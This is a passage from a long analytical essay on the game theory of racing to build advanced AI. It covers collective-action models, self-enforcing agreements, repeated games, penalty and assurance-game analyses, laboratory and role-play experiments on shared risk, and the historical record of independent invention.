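The calculation also assumes that outsiders don't expand to replace what the group gives up. Schelling pointed out that if enough ships hunt whales without limit, no group of restrained whalers, however large, will be better off. Drivers who stay off a busy road won't relieve congestion if an endless supply of other drivers takes their place. A lighthouse is easier to provide, because it needs only enough contributors to cover its cost. Pacing AI is like whaling if others readily replace the developers who slow down. If newcomers pick up every project that the four developers drop, the four have given up 3 each for nothing. Research on safety methods is more like the lighthouse, since a few companies can pay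 for it and the results are just as useful if the rest contribute nothing.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can act together more easily than large ones. One member may have so much at stake that it provides the common benefit alone, and members can see who isn't contributing. Large groups usually need what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that reach only the people who earn them. The example shows part of the reason, since the minimum coalition grows with the number of developers. If each racer still does 5 of harm in total, spread evenly over more developers, the minimum coalition is 4 out of 5, 13 out of 20, or 61 out of 100.

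There are few frontier developers, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. The billions of people whom an accident would hurt are the kind of group Olson considers least able to cooperate. His theory also predicts that a handful of companies will organise against regulation more easily than the public will organise for it.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

A coalition has to keep its members as well as recruit them. Suppose each member holds back only while restraint still benefits the group. If one developer leaves a coalition of four, the remaining three no longer gain from restraint and go back to racing. The deserter's payoff falls from −1 to −2, so no member has reason to leave. If one leaves a coalition of five, the other four keep holding back, and the deserter's payoff rises from 0 to 2. Full membership is therefore unstable, while a coalition of four can hold together without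 outside enforcement.

The economist Scott Barrett developed this reasoning for treaties between states, which no world government can compel to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he reached a discouraging result: such a treaty can attract many members, but mostly when cooperation would achieve little. Varying the harm *h* in the five-developer example reproduces the pattern:

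| Harm from each racer | Stable coalition | Each gets if all race | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −7 | −6 | −3 |

When racing does little harm, restraint is worthwhile only if all five developers take part, so they all do, and each gains only 0.5. When racing does a lot of harm, restraint is worthwhile for a coalition of just two. The other three then keep racing, and each coalition member gains only 1, compared with the 7 it would gain if all five held back.

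For AI, this means a voluntary pact among a few companies could be both stable and inadequate. It also means growing alarm won't necessarily lead to wider agreements, because more alarm can make a small coalition viable sooner, which gives everyone else a reason to stay out. Barrett's remedy was to write treaties that change the incentives, for instance by restricting trade with states that don't join.

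### When developers meet again

Suppose the developers play the same game every year instead of once, and agree to hold back until somebody cheats and then all race permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A developer that cheats gets 2 that year and −2 every year after, whereas one that keeps to the agreement gets 0 every year.

Let *w* be the weight that a developer places on next year's payoff compared with this year's. The cheat's later losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which equals the gain of 2 when *w* is 0.5. At any higher weight, a developer loses more than it gains by cheating, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

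If the others notice the breach a year late, the cheat collects 2 in each of two years before the punishment starts. The weight then has to be at least 0.71, or at least 0.84 if they notice three years late. Verification can therefore sustain an agreement even if the inspectors cannot fine anyone, because it shortens the time during which the cheat gains.

The weight a developer gives to next year depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be a next year. Suppose a developer values next year, if it comes, at 90% of this year. If breaches are discovered immediately, it will keep the agreement as long as it thinks the chance of the race ending within the year is below about 44%. If they are discovered a year late, that limit drops to about 21%. A developer that could win the race by cheating might never be punished.

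*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models this problem as a game between two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. In each round, each country chooses either a steady pace or an accelerated one. With probability *p*, AGI doesn't arrive, and both countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they have. Otherwise, one of them gets AGI and the game ends.

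When *p* is close to 1, a grim trigger can sustain the steady pace as long as the ordinary returns are better when both countries go steadily than when both accelerate. As *p* falls, the outcome depends more on the size of the prize for being first and on how much acceleration helps to win it. Abraham and colleagues also repeat the standard warning that cooperation unravels when the last round is known. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

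Repeated play is therefore more likely to help in a long contest between AI companies than in a short race that one of them expects to win outright, so it offers less to the people most worried about a sudden, decisive lead.

### What Ostrom found in real commons

A grim trigger is also too harsh for practical use, since one false alarm would end cooperation for ever. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what people do instead by comparing pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had governed themselves, in some cases for centuries, with others whose users had failed.

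Fishers at Alanya in Turkey had fought over the best spots. They eventually agreed to list the fishing sites, draw lots for them each September and move along one site a day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher who arrived at a good site on the right day would immediately notice an intruder and had a strong reason to object.

Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several features. People knew who was entitled to use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most of those who had to follow them could help change them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had easy ways to settle disputes, and governments left them free to organise. Large systems had several layers, with small groups inside bigger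 ones.

AI meets some of these conditions. The leading developers know one another, and they can write rules that suit their own work. But the boundary is uncertain, since a new company or the users of an open-weight model can enter without anyone's permission. Rivals can't watch one another's training runs the way fishers watch a bay. Graduated penalties would need a body that all the developers accept, and competition law may stop companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

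The biggest difference is probably that Ostrom's communities usually had time to adjust their rules after many small failures, each of which left most of the fish or grass in place. AI developers could still learn from minor incidents, but they couldn't learn this way from a serious accident if it were irreversible. Her findings also describe arrangements that survived, so they don't prove that copying those arrangements' features would help a new one survive.

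### Changing what racing pays

In the example, a developer gains 2 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the others do. A penalty above 2 for racing, or a reward above 2 for holding back, would therefore stop it from racing. This would work even if developers didn't trust each other or care about the future. If the regulator detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

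Liability could have the same effect. A racer does 1 unit of harm to each of four rivals, and courts would need to make it pay for just over half of that harm. But a court can't collect from a bankrupt company, or collect anything after a catastrophe that destroys the court too.

Rewards are more expensive than penalties. Paying each of the five developers slightly more than 2 would cost over 10, which is more than they gain together by not racing, and the money would have to come from the public. If a penalty works, the regulator never has to collect it.

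A coalition of four could spend less by paying only the fifth developer. If each member contributed 0.6, the fifth would receive 2.4 for holding back instead of the 2 it earns by racing, and each of the four would end up with −0.6 instead of −1. But this would make being the last to join even more attractive.

Han and colleagues extended their race model to compare penalties and rewards in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). They found that punishing unsafe developers can slow them down, but can also hold back innovation in races where some risk-taking is beneficial. In several scenarios, rewards sped up safe developers without this drawback. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues then modelled a narrower penalty in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). Developers could make a binding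 safety pledge, and only those that broke it faced sanctions. In the short races they modelled, this worked better than punishing every developer that took risks. Like their earlier advice to encourage risk-taking in some races, this result does not account for people outside the industry.

Trade measures let a coalition impose the penalty itself. Suppose each developer that holds back also refuses to do business with racers, and each refusal lowers a racer's payoff by 0.75. One or two such developers are too few to make the others stop. When three hold back, each remaining racer loses 2.25, more than the 2 it gains by racing, so it stops. Once all five have stopped, none would gain by starting again.

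*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) defines the minimum critical coalition as the smallest group that can bring everyone else round in this way. This coalition can be smaller than Schelling's *k*, as it is here, because its members rely on the others to follow. In related work, Heal and Kunreuther show that a group can tip everyone out of a bad stable outcome if a better one is also stable.

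With the trade measures in place, the five developers face an assurance game. Racing is still a developer's best choice if all the others race, but holding back is best if all the others hold back. Governments or companies with something that racers need could create this situation deliberately. They would have to be willing to lose the racers' business while the racing continued, and a racer that could find another supplier would escape the penalty.

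### Is the AI race already an assurance game?

Several researchers think AI development is already an assurance game, so nobody needs to create one. They reject the usual description of it as a prisoner's dilemma (the two-player version of the five-developer dilemma), in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

Suppose two rivals get 4 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. A side that races alone gets 3, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Each side wants to do whatever the other does. If the other side holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is the better choice when *q* is above two-thirds.

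More rivals make this harder. If a developer has four rivals who decide independently, and just one of them racing would spoil the result, each must be about 90% likely to hold back.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make cooperation between AI developers more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four payoffs. Cooperation is easier if joint restraint brings large benefits, joint recklessness brings large losses, and a developer loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by defecting alone. In the example, improving any one of these payoffs by one point lowers the required probability of the other developer cooperating from two-thirds to one-half. Companies and governments can therefore make restraint more likely by changing the payoffs, even without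 increasing trust between developers.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the fullest case about rivalry between states. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, assume that the first state to have it could overpower all the others. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from it. A nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent might attack American data centres to protect it. A system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And the few people who did control it could overthrow democracy at home.

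If these dangers are large enough, a state that expects its rival not to build superintelligence does not want to build it either. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If we read the other payoffs in the way that fits their argument, a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough.

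The low figure comes almost entirely from valuing joint restraint at 10, a number they chose for illustration. They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build. So even on their account, a state should hold back only if it has good reason to think that its rival will too.

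Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In a single round of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If one country accelerates alone, the other country's chance of being first falls from 0.5 to *x*, and both countries bear a risk that lowers their payoffs by *c* each. The accelerating country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* − *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and an assurance game if *c* is above 2. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

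A philosophy teacher makes the same point with a different model in a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In this model, the winner gains as much as the loser loses, but the winner may lose control of its AI, causing a catastrophe for both sides. If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10%. The heads of several AI companies have called the risk serious, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put it at 10% or more.

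But a race can be an assurance game and still leave very little room for cooperation. In this model, if the chance of catastrophe is 11%, each side must be about 90% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If the chance is 20%, each needs to be only 44% sure. Proving that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma therefore shows that an agreement could be stable, but not that cautious governments would sign one.

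Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, run into a similar difficulty. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because racing brings risks of war, misuse and loss of control. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because thieves could copy the leader's AI and rivals could sabotage its data centres, so the leader might never gain a decisive lead.

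Racing now has no advantage over restraint if the rival is certain to hold back. But if the rival races, racing still yields 1 and restraint yields 0, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state's choice affects its rival's. A state that races persuades its rival that it must race too, while a state that offers to cooperate, or threatens to disable any project that goes too far, might persuade its rival to stop. They also expect cooperation to bring further benefits. If these raised the value of joint restraint to 4, a state would do better to hold back once its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same.

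### How much trust the argument needs

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the strongest reply in 2024, which the forum post quotes. He argued that states which took the danger seriously would also realise that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. In a tight race, any arms control agreement would be very unstable, because "breakout" (a sudden dash for superintelligence) would be too easy. The writer Hunter Ash adds that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those most worried about AI think that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state that honoured the agreement would have nothing to retaliate with.

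This doesn't turn an assurance game back into a dilemma, because a state that knows its rival will hold back still prefers to hold back, however terrible it would be to be left behind. But a state that fears being left behind must be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. In the earlier example, if holding back alone brought −6 instead of 0, the rival would have to be 89% likely to hold back, up from 67%. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore serious even if he is wrong about which game the states are playing.

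Differences between the rivals cause further trouble. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk that the winner's system escapes control, or pause to make it safe. For bitter enemies who are fairly sure what it takes to win, their formulas give these results, in which a safe victory is worth 1 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice:

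| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Each pauses if the other does | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Each pauses if the other does | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 2, evenly matched states can agree to pause, but a state that is well behind will race even if it is certain that the leader has paused. The laggard has little chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by gambling. Trust therefore can't solve the problem, and the leader would have to offer the laggard something or penalize racing.

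Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest, and that growing concern about AI is bringing this closer. One assumption in their model makes that conclusion easier to reach, namely that a pause removes the whole risk. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Another author, Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

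All these calculations also assume that each side knows how the other sees the danger. Suppose the American government would hold back if China did, but thinks there is a 40% chance that China's leaders consider the danger trivial and would race regardless. It can then put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60% at most. With the payoffs in the first example, that is too low, and the United States will race even if China's leaders are in fact as worried as its own. Public statements about the danger may help, but only if the other side believes them.

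Inspections would help more, if states will accept them. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word, but if they see too much, they learn secrets that weaken its defences. AI in general is poorly suited to inspection because military and civilian systems look nearly the same and both will be widespread. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to control because, with present methods, it would need the largest data centres, which are hard to mistake for anything else. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

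## Experiments on races and shared risks

The models discussed so far calculate what developers would do if each consistently pursued its own payoff, which real people often don't. In an experiment, unlike in the AI industry, researchers can set the payoffs, change one at a time and see what volunteers choose.

### A race between two companies for £2

In 2024 and 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han ran a simplified AI race online. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished the experiment. The average age was about 28, and 44% came from South Africa.

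Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and rivals who tied shared the prize. Everyone who finished the experiment also received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work.

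Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Two Safe players got 1 point each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

The drawback of Unsafe development was that a setback at the end could wipe out everything a player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

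The rules imply an average race of nine rounds, which gives these expected payoffs, shown next to what participants did from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Each gets if both always play Safe | Each gets if both always play Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At 10%, the two players do slightly better if both always choose Unsafe, so they have no collective action problem. At 60% and 90%, they would do much better if both always chose Safe, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

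Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected participants' general attitude to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. To measure this attitude, they first had everyone pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

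The researchers added the 10% version later. Unsafe play was more common there, by a margin that was barely statistically significant. But 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version, so the lower risk may not explain the gap. In the regressions, which adjust for nationality, the difference is not significant.

One reason the maximum risk mattered so little may be that a single Unsafe move added only a small risk. If a rival plays Safe throughout a nine-round race, one Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries a risk of about 7% and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 103. Even with a maximum of 90%, the payoff rises to about 99. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, this race would count as extremely decisive, because the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Participants might have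 been more careful if luck had had more effect on who won.

### What went with unsafe choices

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's previous move. In one analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Someone with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival played Unsafe.

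The size of this effect depends on the method. Some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout, perhaps because their first few moves influenced later ones. When the analysis ignored these differences between pairs, a rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a participant who had just played Safe would play Unsafe next. When the analysis adjusted for them, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

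The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of playing Unsafe. This association was significant only when the analysis also controlled for each participant's first move. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play it again.

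Every participant had a rival and a prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A version with no rival, or one in which both players could earn the full prize, would provide a comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant, and that they arrived at their findings about rivals and race position by searching the data rather than by testing predictions.

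The setback also hurt only the participant who suffered it, not the rival or anyone outside the game, and the loser kept the points from each round. When the maximum risk was 90%, this made losing attractive. Against a rival who always played Unsafe, a participant who chose Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 points. Playing Unsafe in every round would yield 7 on average. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, finishing second might offer no protection. The experiment therefore tests whether competitors will gamble with their own winnings, not whether they would take the same chances with other people's safety.

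### When the whole group loses

Climate researchers have run experiments in which a failure hurts everyone in the group. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everybody kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they all lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

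A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. In a group that paid nothing, each student would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%. At 10%, the groups were better off missing the target. At 90%, most of the five groups that failed came close, so their members had paid nearly enough and still stood to lose the rest.

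The players in these groups couldn't talk to each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players make proposals and promises first. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, divided them into 40 groups of ten, and did not mention the climate. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip a player handed in earned every member of the group €0.05. But if the group handed in fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

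An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine members each hand in 15, a member who hands in nothing saves €6 but loses €15, plus €0.75 in payments from the missing chips, so nobody gains by withholding chips. But if nobody else contributes, a member who does wastes money. A dangerous threshold whose location is known therefore creates an assurance game without inspectors or fines.

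In a second version, the players didn't know how much they would lose, only that it would be between €10 and €20. In a third, they knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In a fourth, they knew neither. A spinning wheel determined the unknown numbers after everyone had contributed.

When the threshold is unknown, each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student in the group. The usual payment adds €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group, which turns the assurance game back into a dilemma. Each student would end up with €30 if they all bought every chip they could, and €16 if nobody bought any.

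The groups behaved very differently in the four versions:

| What was unknown | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips handed in | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Sixteen of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold contributed so little that the loss was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but all of them still suffered the loss when the wheel was spun.

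When the students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when they didn't, about four in five contributed less. They also proposed higher targets when the threshold was unknown, and many said afterwards that they had made their proposals to get others to contribute. Public commitments from AI companies may similarly reveal little about what the companies will do unless each has its own reason to keep its word.

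Both failures in the first version happened because one student handed in far fewer chips than promised. A group that aims for exactly 150 chips has none to spare, so any one member can make it fail, unlike in the lake with a thousand fish farms, where one farmer makes almost no difference. But no single student could have saved a group in which the others gave nothing, since 20 chips was the most anyone could buy.

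### How much the group needs to know

Players may not need to know the exact threshold. With the payoffs above, a student who withholds one expensive chip from a group that has just enough chips to be safe saves €1. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, withholding the chip costs the student €0.05 plus 15/*w* euros in expected losses, which is more than the saving when *w* is below about 16. A group that knew the threshold was between 143 and 157 could therefore cooperate almost as if it knew the exact number, but a group facing a range of 130 to 170 would still face the dilemma.

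Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether people respond to a dividing line of this kind and found that small differences in uncertainty around the line changed their behaviour a great deal. Better science might therefore do little for cooperation for a long time and then suddenly make it much easier.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual damage. They still usually contribute too little to stay safe.

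AI developers' situation is closer to that of the groups that failed. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before its makers could lose control of it, or how much safety research it would take to prevent that, and experts disagree about whether there is a sharp threshold. A company that delays a model by three months may lower the risk slightly, but it can't tell whether the delay matters. It bears all the losses from the delay and gets only a small part of the benefit.

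The students at least knew the range of possible thresholds and that every number in it was equally likely. AI has no such agreed range. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some experiments find that groups do worse when they don't know the odds, while others find no significant difference, so it is unclear how much further harm the lack of an agreed range does.

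The students also had nothing to gain by crossing the threshold, whereas an AI developer might expect its most profitable system to be just short of the danger, or just past it. On the other hand, the students contributed only once and got no warning. Developers make decisions repeatedly, so a serious but limited accident could narrow the range of plausible thresholds while there was still time to act.

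Governments could try to create a known threshold by agreeing that development must stop when a system passes a certain test. But the test would have to be a credible sign of danger. In the experiment, contributing the last few chips was worthwhile because the group would otherwise lose money. If negotiators picked a line for convenience, governments would have no such reason to stop at it unless the agreement added a penalty for crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that fear of a catastrophe will be enough, and return to Barrett's earlier proposal of trade restrictions.

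Communication can help people who are already willing to cooperate. In an experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when their members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages didn't change the behaviour of determined free riders, but they helped cooperative players persevere after the group had fallen behind on its investments. Communication would be less useful in AI development if one free rider could cause the catastrophe alone.

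### Playing governments and AI companies

Role-playing games give up the controlled conditions of these experiments to include more of the real situation. The best documented AI game is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three facilitators learned from 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

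A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as passing a law or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to divide its research effort between more powerful AI and safety. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out the consequences, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll, adjusted for earlier safety work, determines whether it is safe.

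The company teams almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent a lot of time warning governments about AI risks but often neglected safety research until the end. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. The American company usually sided with the American government and the Chinese company with the Chinese one, and in quite a few games the losing side attacked to stop the other from finishing. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events, so a team could lose its lead in a single turn.

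Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the dangers and some worked on them professionally.

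Teams sometimes paused before reaching that level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe in the game, though they consider them perhaps less realistic. The best results came when teams recognised the problem early and spent several turns building trust and ways to verify compliance. Negotiations that began near the end usually failed.

In early versions of the games, which had more teams, players who could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern those who did had few useful moves and rarely affected the result. Attempts to cut off the supply of chips slowed progress but didn't stop it, and they made conflict more likely.

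These patterns are weak evidence about real companies and governments, partly because the designers built some of them into the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Each team has its own conditions for winning, which encourages teams to compete. A team that cheats on the final turn faces no later punishment. A facilitator who privately asks a team whether it wants to cheat may also give players the idea.

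The three facilitators helped design the game, decided how players' actions turned out, and co-wrote the paper from their own impressions. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper therefore reports most findings in phrases such as "in quite a few games" rather than as counts, and it does not compare games with different rules. The game was also partly intended from the start to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version after 30 sessions, lists education among the game's aims.

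The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and none of the in-person games took place in China. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese team was usually at least as careful about safety as the American one, they are describing how Western players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to design and run similar games elsewhere so that researchers can compare the results.

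Intelligence Rising can reveal possibilities that a planner might overlook, such as a losing government attacking because it fears what the winner will do, but it can't show how likely they are.

### From students to boards and governments

The Magdeburg experiment is most useful for showing the effect of changing one condition. The groups faced the same chip prices and the same average loss, so the unknown threshold almost certainly caused the collapse in contributions. Larger stakes would not obviously reverse that effect, because they would also increase the incentive to hold back. The exact percentages are much less likely than the effect to carry over to AI companies. In the online race, 58% of all choices were Unsafe, but this does not imply that AI companies would cut corners at that rate.

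Companies might cooperate less than the students did. A purely selfish player facing an unknown threshold would have contributed nothing, but about two-thirds of the students contributed something, most often their ten cheap chips. Fairness cost them €1 at most. A board that would lose billions by being fair, and that answers to shareholders, might act more like the selfish player. Its analysts would also soon notice that a single Unsafe move can win a race.

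But companies and governments also have options that no participant had. They can sign binding contracts, admit inspectors, sue, impose fines, and refuse to trade with a company or country that breaks an agreement. The students in Magdeburg could only make promises, so their failure to meet an unknown threshold is no reason to think that a group with means of enforcement would also fail.

The people who run AI companies also differ from ordinary volunteers in that they chose to enter the race and have stayed in it, so they may be unusually tolerant of risk. In both the online race and the Magdeburg experiment, however, personal attitudes to risk had no detectable effect on behaviour. If that is also true of executives, replacing bold ones with cautious ones would achieve less than changing the conditions under which they compete. But a choice between gambles worth about a pound is a crude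 measure of how someone would treat a risk to millions of people, so we can't tell from this result how much an executive's character matters.

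## The record of other technologies

The governments, companies and scientists who made decisions about past technologies had far more at stake than the volunteers in these experiments. People who think nobody can steer technology usually start their argument with inventions that several people made independently.

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Six people claimed to have been the first to apply electricity to the railway. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" they asked. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes this passage and adds that if such cases are typical, replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples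 in scientific discovery*, argued that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

Such cases are good evidence that a lone inventor changes little. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so if Bell had given up, people would have had the telephone almost as soon. But they are weaker evidence about timing. The 1922 list includes the results on heredity that Gregor Mendel presented in 1865, which three botanists rediscovered only 35 years later, in 1900.

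Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that a discovery is close to inevitable only when enough competent people are working on the problem, and that historians rarely know how many tried and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on it far enough, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

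Suppose 50 teams each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If one team gives up, the chance falls to 99.4%. If 45 give up, it falls to 41%, and the remaining five would need ten years to reach 99.5%. A coalition of most of the teams could therefore delay the result by years, even though losing any one team makes little difference.

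Independent discovery is also rarer than the famous examples suggest. The economist Matt Clancy reviews attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?* In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, more than one team had independently worked on about 2.9% of proteins. Among 6.3 million successful US patent applications, at most 0.02% led to a formal dispute over who invented something first. Clancy calculates that if a year-long project has a 2–3% chance of being duplicated, and that chance stays constant, an idea its discoverer drops has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished for 20 years.

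But most of those ideas were minor. Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be important, as they do with better AI. Duplication also depends on contact between researchers. In the First World War, scientists waited more than a year for enemy journals, and the two sides' research topics diverged. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. AI research has many competent teams that learn from one another, so a researcher or company that stops work alone should expect others to fill the gap quickly. But governments and funders can change how many teams there are and how much they share.

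### The Mechanize essay and its critics

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and says that any barriers people put up only delay its arrival at the bottom. The three wrote the essay for Mechanize, their start-up, which aims to automate the whole economy.

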